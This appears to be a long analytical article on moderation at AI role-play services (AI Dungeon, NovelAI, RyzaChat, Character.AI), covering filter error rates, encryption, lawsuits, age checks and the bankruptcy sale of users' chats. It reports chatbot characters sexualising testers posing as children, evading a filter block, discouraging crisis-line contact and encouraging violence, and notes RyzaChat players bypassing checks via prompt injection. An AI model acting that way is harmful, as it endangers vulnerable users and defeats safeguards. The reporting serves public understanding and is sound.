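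Let $p$ be the chance that the filter blocks a reply, given the story so far. It varies from turn to turn. The share of turns on which all three replies fail is the average of $p^3$, which is never smaller than the cube of the average $p$ and can be far larger. Suppose that one turn in twenty falls in a scene that confuses the filter, where it wrongly blocks 81% of replies, and that it blocks only 1% elsewhere. The overall rate is still 5%, because

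$$0.05 \times 0.81 + 0.95 \times 0.01 = 0.05.$$

All three replies now fail on about 2.7% of turns, or one in 38.

| Replies per turn | Mistaken blocks if failures are independent | Mistaken blocks if they cluster in some scenes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 turn in 20 | 1 turn in 20 |
| 3 | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 38 |
| 10 | 1 in 10 trillion | 1 in 164 |

The extra replies almost eliminate scattered errors. They help much less when a player is stuck in a confusing scene, and in this example that player gets no reply on 53% of turns. Even with ten replies, the player would be blocked on about one turn in eight, and the model would have to write all ten. The clustered rates are invented for illustration.

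Generating several replies also gives the filter more chances to miss something. If a player is steering towards a forbidden scene and the filter catches 95% of forbidden replies, a single reply gets through 5% of the time. With three independent replies, the chance that at least one gets through is $1-0.95^3$, or about 14%. The true figure should be lower, though still above 5%, because the replies are similar and a filter that catches one will usually catch the others. Latitude has accepted some extra misses in exchange for fewer interruptions, which is easier to defend when the model seldom writes forbidden text.

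When every reply fails the filter, the player gets a message and some ways to continue. AI Dungeon's help page on safety settings tells players not to worry about a mistaken block, because the filter is "not always 100% accurate". In 2021, players could have lost their accounts over a similar mistake.

### What Latitude can no longer notice

Because Latitude doesn't penalize players for triggering the filter, it has little use for a record of who does. A player who tries to get a forbidden scene every night for a year is treated the same as one whose harmless story about a ballerina's twisted ankle is blocked by mistake. With no record of flags and no one reading private stories, Latitude is unlikely to notice repeated abuse. A persistent player will also probably get a forbidden reply eventually, since even a filter that misses only a small share of them will let some through after enough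 attempts. Latitude also can't notice when a private story stops being fiction, such as when a player describes a real plan to hurt someone.

Latitude receives a story whenever a player presses the button to continue past a mistaken block, but it gets no comparable signal when the filter misses text it should have stopped. Players who came across such text by accident can submit feedback, but players who wanted it have no reason to. Latitude will therefore see many more of the filter's false positives than its false negatives. If it adjusts the filter using only what players send, it will probably make the filter looser over time without knowing what else is getting through. Latitude could correct for this by testing the filter with its own examples.

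Latitude says in its moderation rules that humans never review cases in which the model hits the limit, but this is true only for players who don't press the button, because pressing it submits the story. The other exceptions, listed in Latitude's *Does the team behind AI Dungeon read my unpublished content?*, also depend on the player's choice, which is a large improvement on 2021. But removing the account name from a submitted story doesn't remove names that the player typed into it, which is how Latitude thinks identifying details ended up in the contractor leak.

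The argument for accepting these losses is that blocking the paragraph already provides most of the benefit. Reading the rest of a user's private stories might identify someone who is dangerous to real children, but nobody has published evidence of how often it does. Latitude wrote in 2023 that players rarely had trouble with its filters, but it gave no figures and was trying to win players back. The encryption of stories would also make such figures harder for anyone else to collect.

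Latitude's promise not to penalize players for private stories also depends on its model providers. Latitude says it no longer relies on a single provider, so no one company can threaten to shut the game down as OpenAI could in 2021. But a provider may still set conditions. OpenAI's current rule, for example, cuts off developers that let persistent offenders continue, and Latitude could not accept that rule and keep its promise.

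### Judging what players publish

Latitude does most of its moderating when a player publishes something. Its guidelines illustrate four ratings with examples. Defeating a dragon can be rated Everyone, an adventure like *The Lord of the Rings* is Teen, and *Schindler's List* and *The Silence of the Lambs* would be Mature. Explicit sex between consenting adults is permitted as Unrated, which readers can filter out. The guidelines ban some material from publication entirely, including hate speech, sexual violence, incest and any sexual content involving minors.

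The last of these rules deals with ambiguous ages, which make fiction hard to classify. A note saying that all characters are over 18 doesn't help if the story is set in a high school, because under the guidelines the context overrides the disclaimer. The same approach would be much riskier in private play, where a program has to apply it to an unfinished story within seconds.

Some of the rating rules are still simple word matches. Any mention of a succubus makes a scenario at least Mature, and "NSFW" makes it Unrated. A mistaken match does little harm, since at worst the story stays available under the wrong label. Moderators can also lock a rating, block publication, or temporarily or permanently stop a player from publishing. They reserve complete bans for serious or frequent violations and for players who try to get around a restriction.

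Latitude's content rules differ by product. Its *Voyage Community Guidelines*, which cover a newer product where players create and share worlds, prohibit publishing explicit sexual content. Private worlds have the same single limit as private stories in AI Dungeon. Voyage's ratings are also supposed to reflect a world's overall tone rather than the presence of one concept, which should avoid some of the succubus problem. Latitude is still revising the AI Dungeon list. In November 2025 it moved several kinds of content between Mature and Unrated, then published a correction thirteen days later because one of the moves hadn't happened.

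### NovelAI and the key to the stories

NovelAI launched in late April 2021, while AI Dungeon's players were in revolt, and 6,000 people joined its Discord server within days. It opened its public test on 16 June. CoreWeave, which rents NovelAI its computers, counted more than 10,000 active subscribers and 40,000 registered users after three months, though it used these figures to advertise its own services.

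According to CoreWeave, some users thought of their characters almost as family, and NovelAI let people load their existing story files at launch and keep playing. This removed one of the main obstacles to leaving their previous service, since the model can continue any story from its text.

NovelAI's model was probably weaker than the one its users had left behind at AI Dungeon. Its main model that year, Sigurd, was a version of GPT-J that NovelAI had trained further on novels and short stories. GPT-J had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while GPT-3 had 175 billion. But anyone could download GPT-J and run it, so NovelAI had no provider that could inspect the text or demand a filter.

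NovelAI has kept to this arrangement. It first built several models of its own. In *Celebrating 3 Years of Imagined Worlds* (2024), it announced that it was training Llama 3 70B, a much larger open model from Meta, on a further 400 to 500 billion tokens. Because NovelAI runs the model on machines it rents, Meta doesn't receive the stories.

Unlike AI Dungeon, NovelAI encrypts each story in the user's browser before saving it. According to *Privacy and Security*, an unofficial user guide, logging in creates an encryption key that unlocks the keystore, a file containing a separate key for each story. Stories are decrypted only on the user's device, so anyone who copied the stored files from NovelAI's servers would get unreadable text.

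A user who forgets the password therefore loses the stories. NovelAI can reset the password, but it warns in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that doing so deletes everything stored remotely, because the company cannot recover it. Changing a password while logged in is safe, since the software can encrypt everything again with the new key. Users can also keep stories only in their browser, but clearing the browser's data may delete them.

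Latitude considered this system and rejected it. Latitude says in *How does AI Dungeon encrypt player data?* that thousands of its players would have lost their stories for good, and that keeping the keys on its own server makes it easier to support phones and several devices. It also argues that the extra security is "minimal", because the story has to reach the model in readable form either way.

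Latitude is right that a story's text is exposed on its way to the model. On NovelAI's most expensive plan, the model can take in 8,192 tokens, or about 32,000 characters, at once. Over months of writing, nearly all of a long story will pass through the servers in plain text, one section at a time. NovelAI says it neither stores nor logs this text, but users can't verify that.

For stored stories, the best evidence against Latitude's argument is the company's own history. If AI Dungeon's players had held the keys in 2021, AetherDevSecOps would have downloaded hundreds of thousands of unreadable files. A server that holds the key may decrypt a story for anyone who tricks it into accepting the request. Latitude has said that even its employees "cannot see" private stories, but because the company holds the key, that depends on its rules and access controls. NovelAI's stored copies are unreadable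 whatever its rules are.

NovelAI's encryption doesn't prevent it from filtering. Every request reaches the model in plain text, so NovelAI could check each one, as Latitude does. But the encryption does prevent NovelAI from searching old stories for a pattern, reviewing an account after a complaint, or giving investigators a readable copy of a saved story. Its help pages describe no filter on stories and promise an "unprecedented level of freedom". Human moderation appears only in Explore, a public gallery for generated images, where staff review every post before it goes up. NovelAI has also kept certain image tools out of Explore because they are "harder to moderate and easier to misuse".

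If someone uses NovelAI to write sexual stories about children, the company is therefore unlikely to find out unless the writer shares them. Latitude's filter would stop at least some of those stories as the model wrote them. NovelAI gives all its users, including those with bad intentions, better protection from leaks and curious staff.

### Zeta: complaints without figures

Outsiders may learn little when a service such as Zeta changes its rules. *Zeta AI and the Crisis of Creative Freedom*, a podcast episode from 1 December 2026 (HYPERMANGA!, 2026), described a backlash over restrictive moderation, technical faults and the sudden removal of Zeta's mobile apps. Users on Reddit complained about lost creative freedom, and some were cancelling subscriptions and looking for alternatives.

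The episode's summary contains no numbers and no statement from the company, so it is evidence that people were complaining, but not of how strict the filter had become or how many users left. It mentions safety regulation and the protection of minors only as pressures on developers in general. It also doesn't identify who removed the apps. If Apple or Google did, their role was roughly that of OpenAI with Latitude in 2021, as an outside company that could cut a service off from its users. If Zeta's own company withdrew them, it could have done so for commercial or technical reasons unrelated to the stories. Users who noticed stricter replies and a missing app in the same period could easily have assumed that both had the same cause.

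### Atelier Ryza: protecting a character

RyzaChat: AI, a game by the Japanese developer Spiral AI, lets players talk to Ryza, the heroine of a series of role-playing games, and its filters protect her character. *Atelier Ryza AI chatbot game developer to place restrictions on user inputs* (Zotomayor, 2026) reported that in late September 2026 Spiral AI announced an October update that would restrict what players can type. The company said it would not tolerate actions that "disparage or damage the integrity of the source material".

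The game already had three checks. First, a model called the Game Master breaks down the player's message and removes inappropriate words before passing it on. Second, the model that plays Ryza has instructions not to discuss topics unrelated to her character or the game's setting. Third, the system removes any reply that contains inappropriate expressions. It also keeps inappropriate content out of the character's memory.

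In AI Dungeon, a questionable line stays in the history and sets off the filter again. The rule about memory addresses this problem. If the system never stores the line, consecutive failures should be less likely, but Ryza will probably forget part of a conversation that the player remembers. The Game Master can cause a similar mismatch, because Ryza may answer an edited version of what the player typed.

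Players got around these checks by prompt injection, writing messages that the model treats as instructions from the developer. Spiral AI is also considering a limit on message length, which would leave less room for such instructions but would affect all players who like to write full paragraphs to Ryza.

Strict checks do less damage in the Ryza game than they would in AI Dungeon, where almost any subject might belong in somebody's story. A player who wants Ryza to discuss something outside her world is asking for something the game never offered, so a refusal can even be good characterisation. But Spiral AI's standard is much vaguer than Latitude's single category. It covers attempts to make Ryza say things that violate "public order and morals". It also covers disparaging the source material, which might include a joke at her expense.

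The developer's reasons also explain why it cares about private conversations. The series is harmed mainly when a player posts a rude line and strangers take it as something the real character would say. AI Dungeon can wait until a player publishes on AI Dungeon's own site, where it controls the rules. A screenshot of Ryza can appear on any social network, so the developer limits the input to try to prevent such screenshots.

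Spiral AI also objects to altered or forged screenshots of the game, which a filter can't prevent because anyone with image-editing software can make one without typing anything to Ryza. The company has started sending takedown requests and complaints to the platforms that host them. A record of what the game wrote would make it easier to prove that an image is fake, so a company in Spiral AI's position has a reason to keep readable copies of its players' conversations.

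## Character.AI from 2022 to 2026: a filter that blocked too much and too little

Since early 2023, users of Character.AI have complained that its filter cuts off harmless scenes. Over the same years, parents and journalists found its characters drawing children into sexual, violent and suicidal role-play. The company tightened the filter, then in November 2025 stopped relying on it as the main protection for children and ended open-ended chat for users it believed to be under 18.

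### The service and its filter

Former Google engineers Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas founded Character.AI in 2021 and launched the service in September 2022. Users write their own characters, with personalities and backstories, and can let strangers chat with them. Some are stock figures such as "School Bully", some come from films or games, and some imitate real people. According to the company's rules, archived in May 2026 in ConductAtlas' *Under-18 Restricted AI Model*, there are hundreds of millions of user-made characters.

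AI Dungeon narrates a story about the player's character. On Character.AI, the character addresses the user directly, in text messages and sometimes voice calls, and the conversation can go on for months. A sentence that one user reads as fiction can be personal advice to a lonely 14-year-old.

Character.AI forbids pornography, and a spokesperson told 404 Media in 2024 that it would not be supported "at any point in the future" (*'No Bot is Themselves Anymore'*). The filter is also supposed to stop depictions of suicide and self-harm. Carolina News & Reporter, a student newsroom in South Carolina, says users needed to be only 13 because the filter was supposed to keep explicit content out. So for the first two years, adults who wanted dark stories had the same filter as 13-year-olds.

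In December 2024 the company described changes to the system, including classifiers that check both what the user types and what the character replies (Dataconomy, *Character AI makes long delayed safety updates after tragic allegations*, 2024). It also restricted users from editing a character's replies; such edits can steer what the model writes next.

The company also built a separate model for users under 18. It told users it aimed to guide this model away from sensitive or suggestive replies, according to Axios' *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit*. The archived rules describe the teen model's classifiers as "more conservative" than those for adults, which presumably means they act at lower scores. Teenagers could reach only a narrower set of characters, and mentioning suicide sometimes brought up a pop-up with a crisis line number. All of this depended on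 knowing which users were teenagers, and a child could give a false birth date.

### Scenes the filter cut off

*Make Character.AI Filter free!* (2023), a petition of 25 January 2023, called the filter too restrictive and asked the company to remove it. It collected 2,155 signatures, very few for a service that soon had millions of users. The petition objects to the ban on explicit content but gives no example of a harmless scene that the filter blocked.

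In the summer of 2024, many users told 404 Media that their characters had changed. One user's version of Juri Han, a fighter from the *Street Fighter* games, would no longer fight. The same user complained that the filter kept interfering with role-play that was never sexual. Another user, who liked dark plots, found the filter boring and sometimes closed the app when it kept appearing.

Some of the complaints in that article seem unrelated to a filter. A 28-year-old woman talked to several versions of Astarion, a character from *Baldur's Gate*. Around 22 June they became interchangeable, asked the same question repeatedly, and forgot everything except the last message or two. Removing replies doesn't shorten a model's memory. The company denied making any major change and suggested that some users had been included in a test of new features. It had also recently announced that it could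 serve an hour of conversation for less than a cent. A cheaper way of running the model would explain the forgetting better than a stricter filter would, though the only evidence for it is the timing.

Users see only the reply, so a filter, a retrained model or a cheaper model can each make a character seem duller. This makes complaints about the filter hard to count, because some probably have another cause, and some users who blamed the model may have been seeing the filter's effects.

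In late 2024 Character.AI also began removing imitations of copyrighted characters but did not remove them all, according to TechRadar's *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore*. Around October 2025 it removed Disney's characters after a legal demand. Under-18s lost access to some of the most popular characters, including those from well-known fiction and imitations of celebrities, as Harrison Dupré reported in *Character.AI Restricts Minors from Interacting With Bots Based on Real People*. These restrictions didn't involve judging a scene, but for someone halfway through a story, losing the character was worse than a blocked reply.

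### Conversations it let through

Carolina News & Reporter found users who complained that the filter blocked too little. One had tried to get sexual replies past it and found it "surprisingly easy". Another had not wanted any, but her character suddenly began to act out a rape during a role-play. The newsroom also saw screenshots on Reddit of conversations that implied sexual contact with children.

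Some of the worst cases were characters devoted to suicide. Futurism found a large number of them in late 2024, as Harrison Dupré (2026) recalls in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*. Their descriptions often advertised skill in "suicide prevention", but the conversations romanticised suicide, and one character discouraged the reporter from contacting a crisis line. A program that checked only the descriptions could easily have mistaken these characters for a support service.

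*Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) describes other cases. In 2024 the BBC found characters that imitated two dead British teenagers, one of them a murder victim. In October 2025 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found a character that imitated the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein and had logged more than 3,000 conversations. It kept flirting with an adult reporter after she told it she was a child. Character.AI later took down several characters the Bureau had pointed out.

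Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* recounts an exchange from a court filing in which another tester posed as a 12-year-old. The character claimed to be 21, and the conversation became sexual. After the filter blocked one message, the character suggested moving to a private chat, although the conversation was already private.

These tests show that the failures happened but not how often, because the testers went looking for them.

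Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, formed an emotional and sexual relationship with a character in 2023 and died by suicide in February 2024. In one of his last conversations, the character told him to "come home". His mother, Megan Garcia, told the US Senate that chatbots had "manipulated and sexually groomed" him (Garcia (2025)).

### How one filter can fail both ways

At Character.AI's volume, even an accurate filter would make some errors of both kinds. In June 2024 the company said it handled about 20,000 requests a second, or roughly 1.7 billion a day. Suppose that each request produces one reply, that one reply in 10,000 breaks the rules, and that the filter catches 95% of those and wrongly blocks one harmless reply in 1,000. Every day it would let through about 8,600 forbidden replies and block about 1.7 million harmless ones. Both groups of critics could find many examples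 to post, even though the filter would be right on 99.9% of replies. These error rates are invented, and the reports above suggest that the real ones were worse.

The filter stopped a fighting-game character from fighting, while other users' characters continued sexual role-play with someone who had said she was a child. Neither the volume nor the filter's threshold explains this pattern in the complaints.

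One reason is that the filter scores each message separately, while much of the harm came from whole conversations. A classifier could not reasonably flag "Come home" without knowing that the user is 14, that he has talked about suicide, and what "home" means in the story. A punch looks violent without any context, so such a filter will be most sensitive to vivid scenes, which are common in fiction, and least sensitive to slow manipulation in mild language.

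Blocking a message also leaves the rest of the conversation in the model's context, so in the test with the supposed 12-year-old, the model's next reply was most likely to continue in the same direction. Ending the conversation would have worked better, but if the service did that after every flag, mistaken flags would end stories that people had spent months on.

Another reason is that the model and the filter worked against each other. Users of the service's main subreddit complained that characters turned every scene into a flirtation, and also that the filter blocked a hug. Both can happen if the model tends to produce romance, because a filter at the end of the process can only remove the replies that go too far. It can block a hug for a user who wants one and still let the model push an unwilling user towards a love scene, as long as each reply stays within the limit.

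Instructions to the model don't reliably remove that tendency. Kaushik Roy, a chatbot researcher at the University of South Carolina, told Carolina News & Reporter that a model will very probably follow a guideline, with an "off chance" that it won't. On a service with over a billion requests a day, even rare failures happen constantly.

The characters also make filtering harder. Someone who creates a "School Bully" character wants it to be cruel, and removing the cruelty would spoil the scene, but the same lines could do real damage to a child who is being bullied. The right decision depends on who is reading, and the classifier processes only text. Character.AI's separate model for teenagers was a sensible response, but it protected only those who had given their real age.

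### Lawsuits and the end of open chat for minors

Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google in October 2024, arguing that the service had caused her son's death. Harrison Dupré calls the case the first of its kind. In December, two Texas families sued over the treatment of children aged 11 and 17. According to their suit, a character told the 17-year-old to harm himself and suggested that killing his parents could be a reasonable response to limits on his screen time. The company announced its teen model the same month. Garcia's case has since been settled, according to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026).

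All the parents in these two lawsuits said they hadn't known that their children used the service. The company has since added a tool that emails parents a weekly report on their child's activity. The teenager has to enter the parent's address to start it, so it would not have helped a parent whose child kept the app secret.

States then brought their own cases. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on 8 January, alleges that the company exposed children to sexual conduct, encouraged suicide and lacked adequate filtering. Pennsylvania's medical board went to court in May over characters that claimed to be licensed professionals. The Pennsylvania case concerns a harm that the filter was not built to detect, since a classifier for sex or violence is not designed to stop a polite character who gives medical advice.

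On 29 October 2025 Character.AI announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by 25 November. Until then they could chat for up to two hours a day, a limit the company would lower before the cutoff. Karandeep Anand, then the chief executive, told *The New York Times* that "for teen users, chatbots are not the way for entertainment". The company cited questions from regulators. The Federal Trade Commission was already investigating Character.AI and six other companies over chatbots and children.

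Under-18s could still reread their old conversations and make videos, stories and streams with characters. Kentucky alleges that the Stories feature let them set up romantic and violent scenes between characters. If so, the company still needed a filter for minors, though for a child, watching two characters talk is different from having a character claim to love him.

The ban eliminated both kinds of filter error for teenagers by ending their chats. It hurt teenagers who had used the service harmlessly and those who had come to depend on it. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families, called the ban a "good first step", but objected that the company had not addressed the psychological effect of cutting off young users so suddenly, and that the features that encouraged dependence would remain for adults.

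The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found that some banned users moved to large uncensored services and to small new platforms with fewer restrictions, including some run by individuals. It did not report how many of these users were children. Any children among them moved from a service with a weak filter to one that may have none.

### Checking the user's age

Enforcing the ban depended mostly on identifying users under 18. The company introduced what it calls an age assurance model, which estimates a user's age partly from the kinds of characters they choose, according to *Character.AI is banning minors from AI character chats*. *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users* reports that the model also uses their conversations and connected social media accounts. JD Supra's *Social Links* adds that the company planned to use uploaded identity documents.

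Estimating age is in one way easier than filtering messages, because minors are much more common among users than forbidden text is among messages. Suppose 18 million users claim to be adults and one million of them are minors. A model that catches 90% of the minors and mistakes 5% of the adults for minors would identify 900,000 minors, miss 100,000, and lock out 850,000 adults. About half of its flags would be right, compared with under 1% in the earlier example of rare violations.

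But the age model's mistakes are far more serious. When a filter makes an error, the user loses a paragraph and can usually try again. An adult misjudged as a minor loses the entire chat service until they prove their age. Adults who like characters from cartoons or school stories seem the most likely to be misjudged, because choice of characters is one of the signals. A minor whom the age model takes for an adult now gets the adult model, which has less conservative classifiers.

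Kentucky alleged in January 2026, six weeks after the ban began, that a child could still reach open-ended chat by entering a fake birth date. Character.AI may not have finished introducing its restrictions by then. In a sworn statement to the bankruptcy court, its new chief executive described several months of restrictions that began in October 2025 and eventually ended open-ended chat for minors (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*).

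The loss of privacy mainly affects people who broke no rule. A message filter can score a reply and discard the result, but an age model has to assess a person from what they say and whom they talk to, then attach that assessment to their account. An adult wrongly classed as a minor can correct the error by handing over an identity document, which links a real name to private role-play that may be sexual or about past abuse. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) noted questions about the verification process the day after the announcement, and Jain said that the company had not explained how it would protect privacy.

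The law gives companies a reason to accept these drawbacks. COPPA, the US federal children's privacy law, applies to services that are aimed at children under 13 or whose operators know they have users that young. ConductAtlas argues that Character.AI's special model for minors shows that the company knows it has them as users, which triggers COPPA. This goes too far, because a company can know it has 15-year-old users without knowing of any under 13.

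A 2024 amendment to Colorado's privacy act introduced extra duties for platforms that know a user is under 18 or wilfully disregard it. Georgetown Law (2025) examined what counts as wilful disregard, using Roblox, TikTok and Character.AI as examples. It listed ways a platform can learn a user's age, including the birth date given at sign-up and age-related data in network traffic. A company that already collects such signals will find it hard to claim ignorance, and harder still if it builds a model to estimate users' ages, because the estimates record what the company had reason to suspect.

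In October 2026, after the ban, the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia asked that any buyer of the service be required to have effective age checks, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats*. They counted 2.1 million American accounts whose owners had declared themselves under 18. They also warned that the company may have classified other children's data as adult data, which happens when a child lies about their age at sign-up and the service doesn't detect it.

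### Whether the filter drove users away

Angry Reddit users have been declaring Character.AI dead for years. The table gives the public figures for its audience. The Decoder's *Character AI keeps young people glued to their smartphones* reports the 2025 figures, which come from Anand.

| Date | Monthly users | Average use per day | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | about 20 million | not given | an investor's post, quoted by 404 Media |
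| 2025 | 20 million | 80 minutes | the chief executive, in The Decoder |
| October 2026 | about 12 million | 120 minutes | his successor's sworn statement, in Rijo |

The filter was already in place when the petition began in January 2023. The audience then grew to about 20 million and was still about that size in October 2025. The strict filter evidently didn't prevent this growth, even though many rivals offered sexual role-play. Some people may still have left or never joined because of the filter, but the totals can't show whether they did.

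The audience later fell by about eight million, or 40%. The youth ban explains part of this. In October 2025, under 10% of users, or fewer than two million people, said they were minors. Even if all of them had left, more than six million departures would remain unexplained. The ban could account for the entire fall only if about 40% of users were minors. That is not impossible, since Anand described most users as Gen Z or younger and many children presumably lied about their age. Minors who stayed for the videos and stories may also still count as monthly users, which would leave more of the fall unexplained.

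Part of the decline among minors came before the ban. Dataconomy's *Character AI is closing the door on under 18 users* (2025) reports a noticeable drop in their numbers after the company added teen safeguards, including time warnings and limits on romantic dialogue. This is probably the best evidence that restrictions drove some people away, although the teenagers could also have left because of publicity over the lawsuits or because their parents found out.

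Adults had many other reasons to leave. The company introduced advertising in the app in mid-2025 and in-app purchases in early 2026. Monthly advertising revenue grew from about $0.5 million in July 2025 to about $2.5 million in August 2026. The company also stopped developing its own models to save money and adapted freely available ones, according to a statement by its chief executive quoted secondhand in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026).

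404 Media's *‘Lobotomized’: Character.AI Is Showing What AI Enshittification Looks Like* describes a user revolt in 2026, with hundreds of hostile posts and several new subreddits for people who wanted to resist the changes or find alternatives. Users complained about advertisements, usage limits, new filters and age checks. But a feedback thread with about 1,000 comments, almost all negative, was about a new model called PipSqueak 2, which had replaced several that users liked. Commenters called it generic and overdramatic, and one said it felt "lobotomized", which could describe either a heavily filtered model or a cheap one.

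Subscription revenue doesn't suggest that paying adults left in large numbers either. It rose from about $0.6 million a month in January 2024 to $2.8 million in August 2026. The company attributes the growth partly to marketing, and higher spending by some subscribers could hide the loss of others. Still, paying adults were among those with the most reason to resent a filter designed partly for children, and their payments grew while the total audience shrank.

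The averages of 80 and 120 minutes a day probably measure different things. Garcia cited public reports of more than two hours a day in September 2025, when the audience was still about 20 million. The increase is therefore weak evidence that casual users left and devoted ones stayed. Rijo also points out that the company didn't specify in the statement whether it measured the 120 minutes or the 12 million users before or after it shut minors out.

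Ordinary turnover was also very large. According to another court document, the service had about 163 million current and past users, so more than nine in ten of them were no longer active in a given month. Most of those probably left because they lost interest, as people do with any app. If several million users left in anger over a year, they would be hard to pick out.

Character.AI would have been in financial trouble even if the filter had driven nobody away. It spent about $10 million a month on computing in 2025, while its total monthly revenue never exceeded $5.3 million. Most users paid nothing, so keeping more of them would have raised the computing bill as well as the advertising income. According to the company, the business would have been unsustainable even without its legal problems (Koebler, 2026, *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*).

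The filter seems to have hurt the company more by blocking too little than by blocking too much. Users responded to overblocking with petitions and angry subreddits, but the audience kept growing. The content the filter missed led to lawsuits, legal bills and investigations, which brought about the youth ban and the age checks that many remaining users resented. When the company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, it blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) and did not mention users who had left over the filter.

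## Character.AI's bankruptcy: stored role-play as an asset

Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Its servers held years of users' private role-play, which became part of what it could sell to pay creditors. By 2 December it had chosen a buyer for the app and the adult users' chats. Forty-two attorneys general had already asked the court to reject the terms, and as of 5 December the judge had not ruled.

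Character.AI's product depends on stored conversations, because a character can recall last week's scene only if the company has kept it. According to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026), the company stores every exchange. Someone who stopped using the service in 2023 gains almost nothing from this storage, but the company presumably still has their chats unless they deleted them.

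### From the filing to the auction

A US company in Chapter 11 bankruptcy can keep operating while it reorganises or sells itself under court supervision. Character Technologies owed more than $50 million and blamed high development costs, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. In a court notice reproduced in its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company proposed to sell nearly everything it owned "free and clear". A buyer on those terms takes the property without the seller's debts or most legal claims against the seller.

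Disney made the first offer, bidding $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of Character.AI's technology, plus certain claims the company held. It did not offer to run the app. Anyone who wanted the app and its accounts had to bid separately, as Rijo explains in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (2026).

On 14 November the company named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had existed for one day, as the opening bidder for the app. The bidder offered $10 million in cash and agreed to take over some debts. An opening bid sets the minimum price for an auction, and in return the bidder often gets a fee if somebody else wins, set here at $350,000. The company asked the court to keep the bidder's financial backer secret, arguing that the name could expose the backer's investment strategy, according to Hong's *Character.AI will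 auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (2026). The judge approved the bid only on condition that the company reveal the backer. It was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, according to Harrison Dupré's *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (2026).

Smirks and Pangs won the auction on 1 December with a bid that Character.AI valued at over $32 million in "cash and other valuable consideration" in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash part at $24.7 million, so the other $7 million or more is probably debts that the buyer will take on. Disney won its licence at the opening price of $20 million. If Smirks and Pangs fails to complete the purchase, Immersive Holdings can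 buy the app instead. The judge will consider both sales on 7 and 8 December, and Character.AI expects to complete them around the end of the month.

Even if Disney pays entirely in cash, the two deals will bring in $44.7 million, less than the company owes. Its creditors therefore benefit from anything that raises the price, including the user accounts. Most users are not creditors and get nothing. The winning bid works out to about $1.50 per US account, but it also covers the app, the brand and the models, so the chats probably sold for less.

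### What the records contain

The chats come from more than 21 million US accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) attributes the total to Kentucky's lawsuit, which cites the company's own records. The total excludes users in other countries, and one person may have several accounts.

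In some of these chats, characters drew children or adults into explicit sexual conversations. In others, people discussed self-harm, eating disorders or suicidal thoughts with characters that posed as therapists and doctors. The company's records link each chat to the user's profile and to technical data such as an IP address, which can show roughly where the person was.

Removing the names would not make the archive anonymous. Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US policy group, warned that detailed chats over several months can identify a person anyway (Smalley, *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*, 2026). Fiction protects users a little, because a stranger can't be sure whether a confession belongs to the user or to the character, but a stranger may also mistake a villain's lines for the user's own wishes.

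### The risk scores

The archive also includes risk scores that Character.AI gave to users it had flagged. The Illinois Attorney General did not explain what the scores measure. They might estimate a user's risk of self-harm, which would make them guesses about mental health. They might instead reflect how often a user broke the content rules, which would suggest that the user writes about sex or violence.

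A risk score, like Character.AI's estimate of a user's age, has to stay on file because it is meant to change how the company treats that person later. Moderation therefore adds a sensitive record about each flagged user, which the user did not write and probably can't see or correct.

The scores also make the archive easier to misuse, because someone looking for vulnerable people among 21 million accounts could sort a list instead of analysing the chats first. According to Rijo's *What the therapist bot heard* (2026), the Consumer Federation of America warned the judge that advertising technology firms and data brokers could exploit the chats. Such firms could use the scores to choose which accounts to examine first.

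Many of the scores are probably wrong, as most flags are when violations are rare. Suppose one account in 1,000 gives real cause for concern, and the scoring system catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Of 21 million accounts, it would correctly flag about 18,900 and wrongly flag about 210,000. These rates are invented, but most flags would be wrong at any similar rates. A new owner could also inherit wrong scores without knowing how the previous owner calculated them.

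A company that kept no scores would struggle to notice harm that develops over many conversations, like the harm to children at issue in the lawsuits against Character.AI. Scores that expire after a few weeks, like the temporary notes OpenAI uses for sensitive conversations, would preserve much of the benefit and leave far less to sell.

### Whether the company may sell the chats

Section 363 of the US Bankruptcy Code restricts the sale of customers' personal information if the company's privacy policy in effect on the day of the filing forbids passing it to outsiders. The company may sell the information if the sale is consistent with that policy. Otherwise, a consumer privacy ombudsman must be appointed, and a judge must then approve the sale and find that nobody has shown it would break another law.

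The first dispute is over what the policy allows. Character.AI told users that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration", but the policy also permits a transfer if someone buys the company. The US Trustee, the part of the Justice Department that oversees bankruptcies, called the policy "ambiguous" in an October filing.

It also pointed out that the company had updated the policy on 1 July 2026, while it was already trying to sell its assets. The test applies only to the version in force on 12 October, so if the July update added the permission, the company would have given itself an exception before that date. The US Trustee wanted the company to put the earlier versions on the record and show how it had told users about changes.

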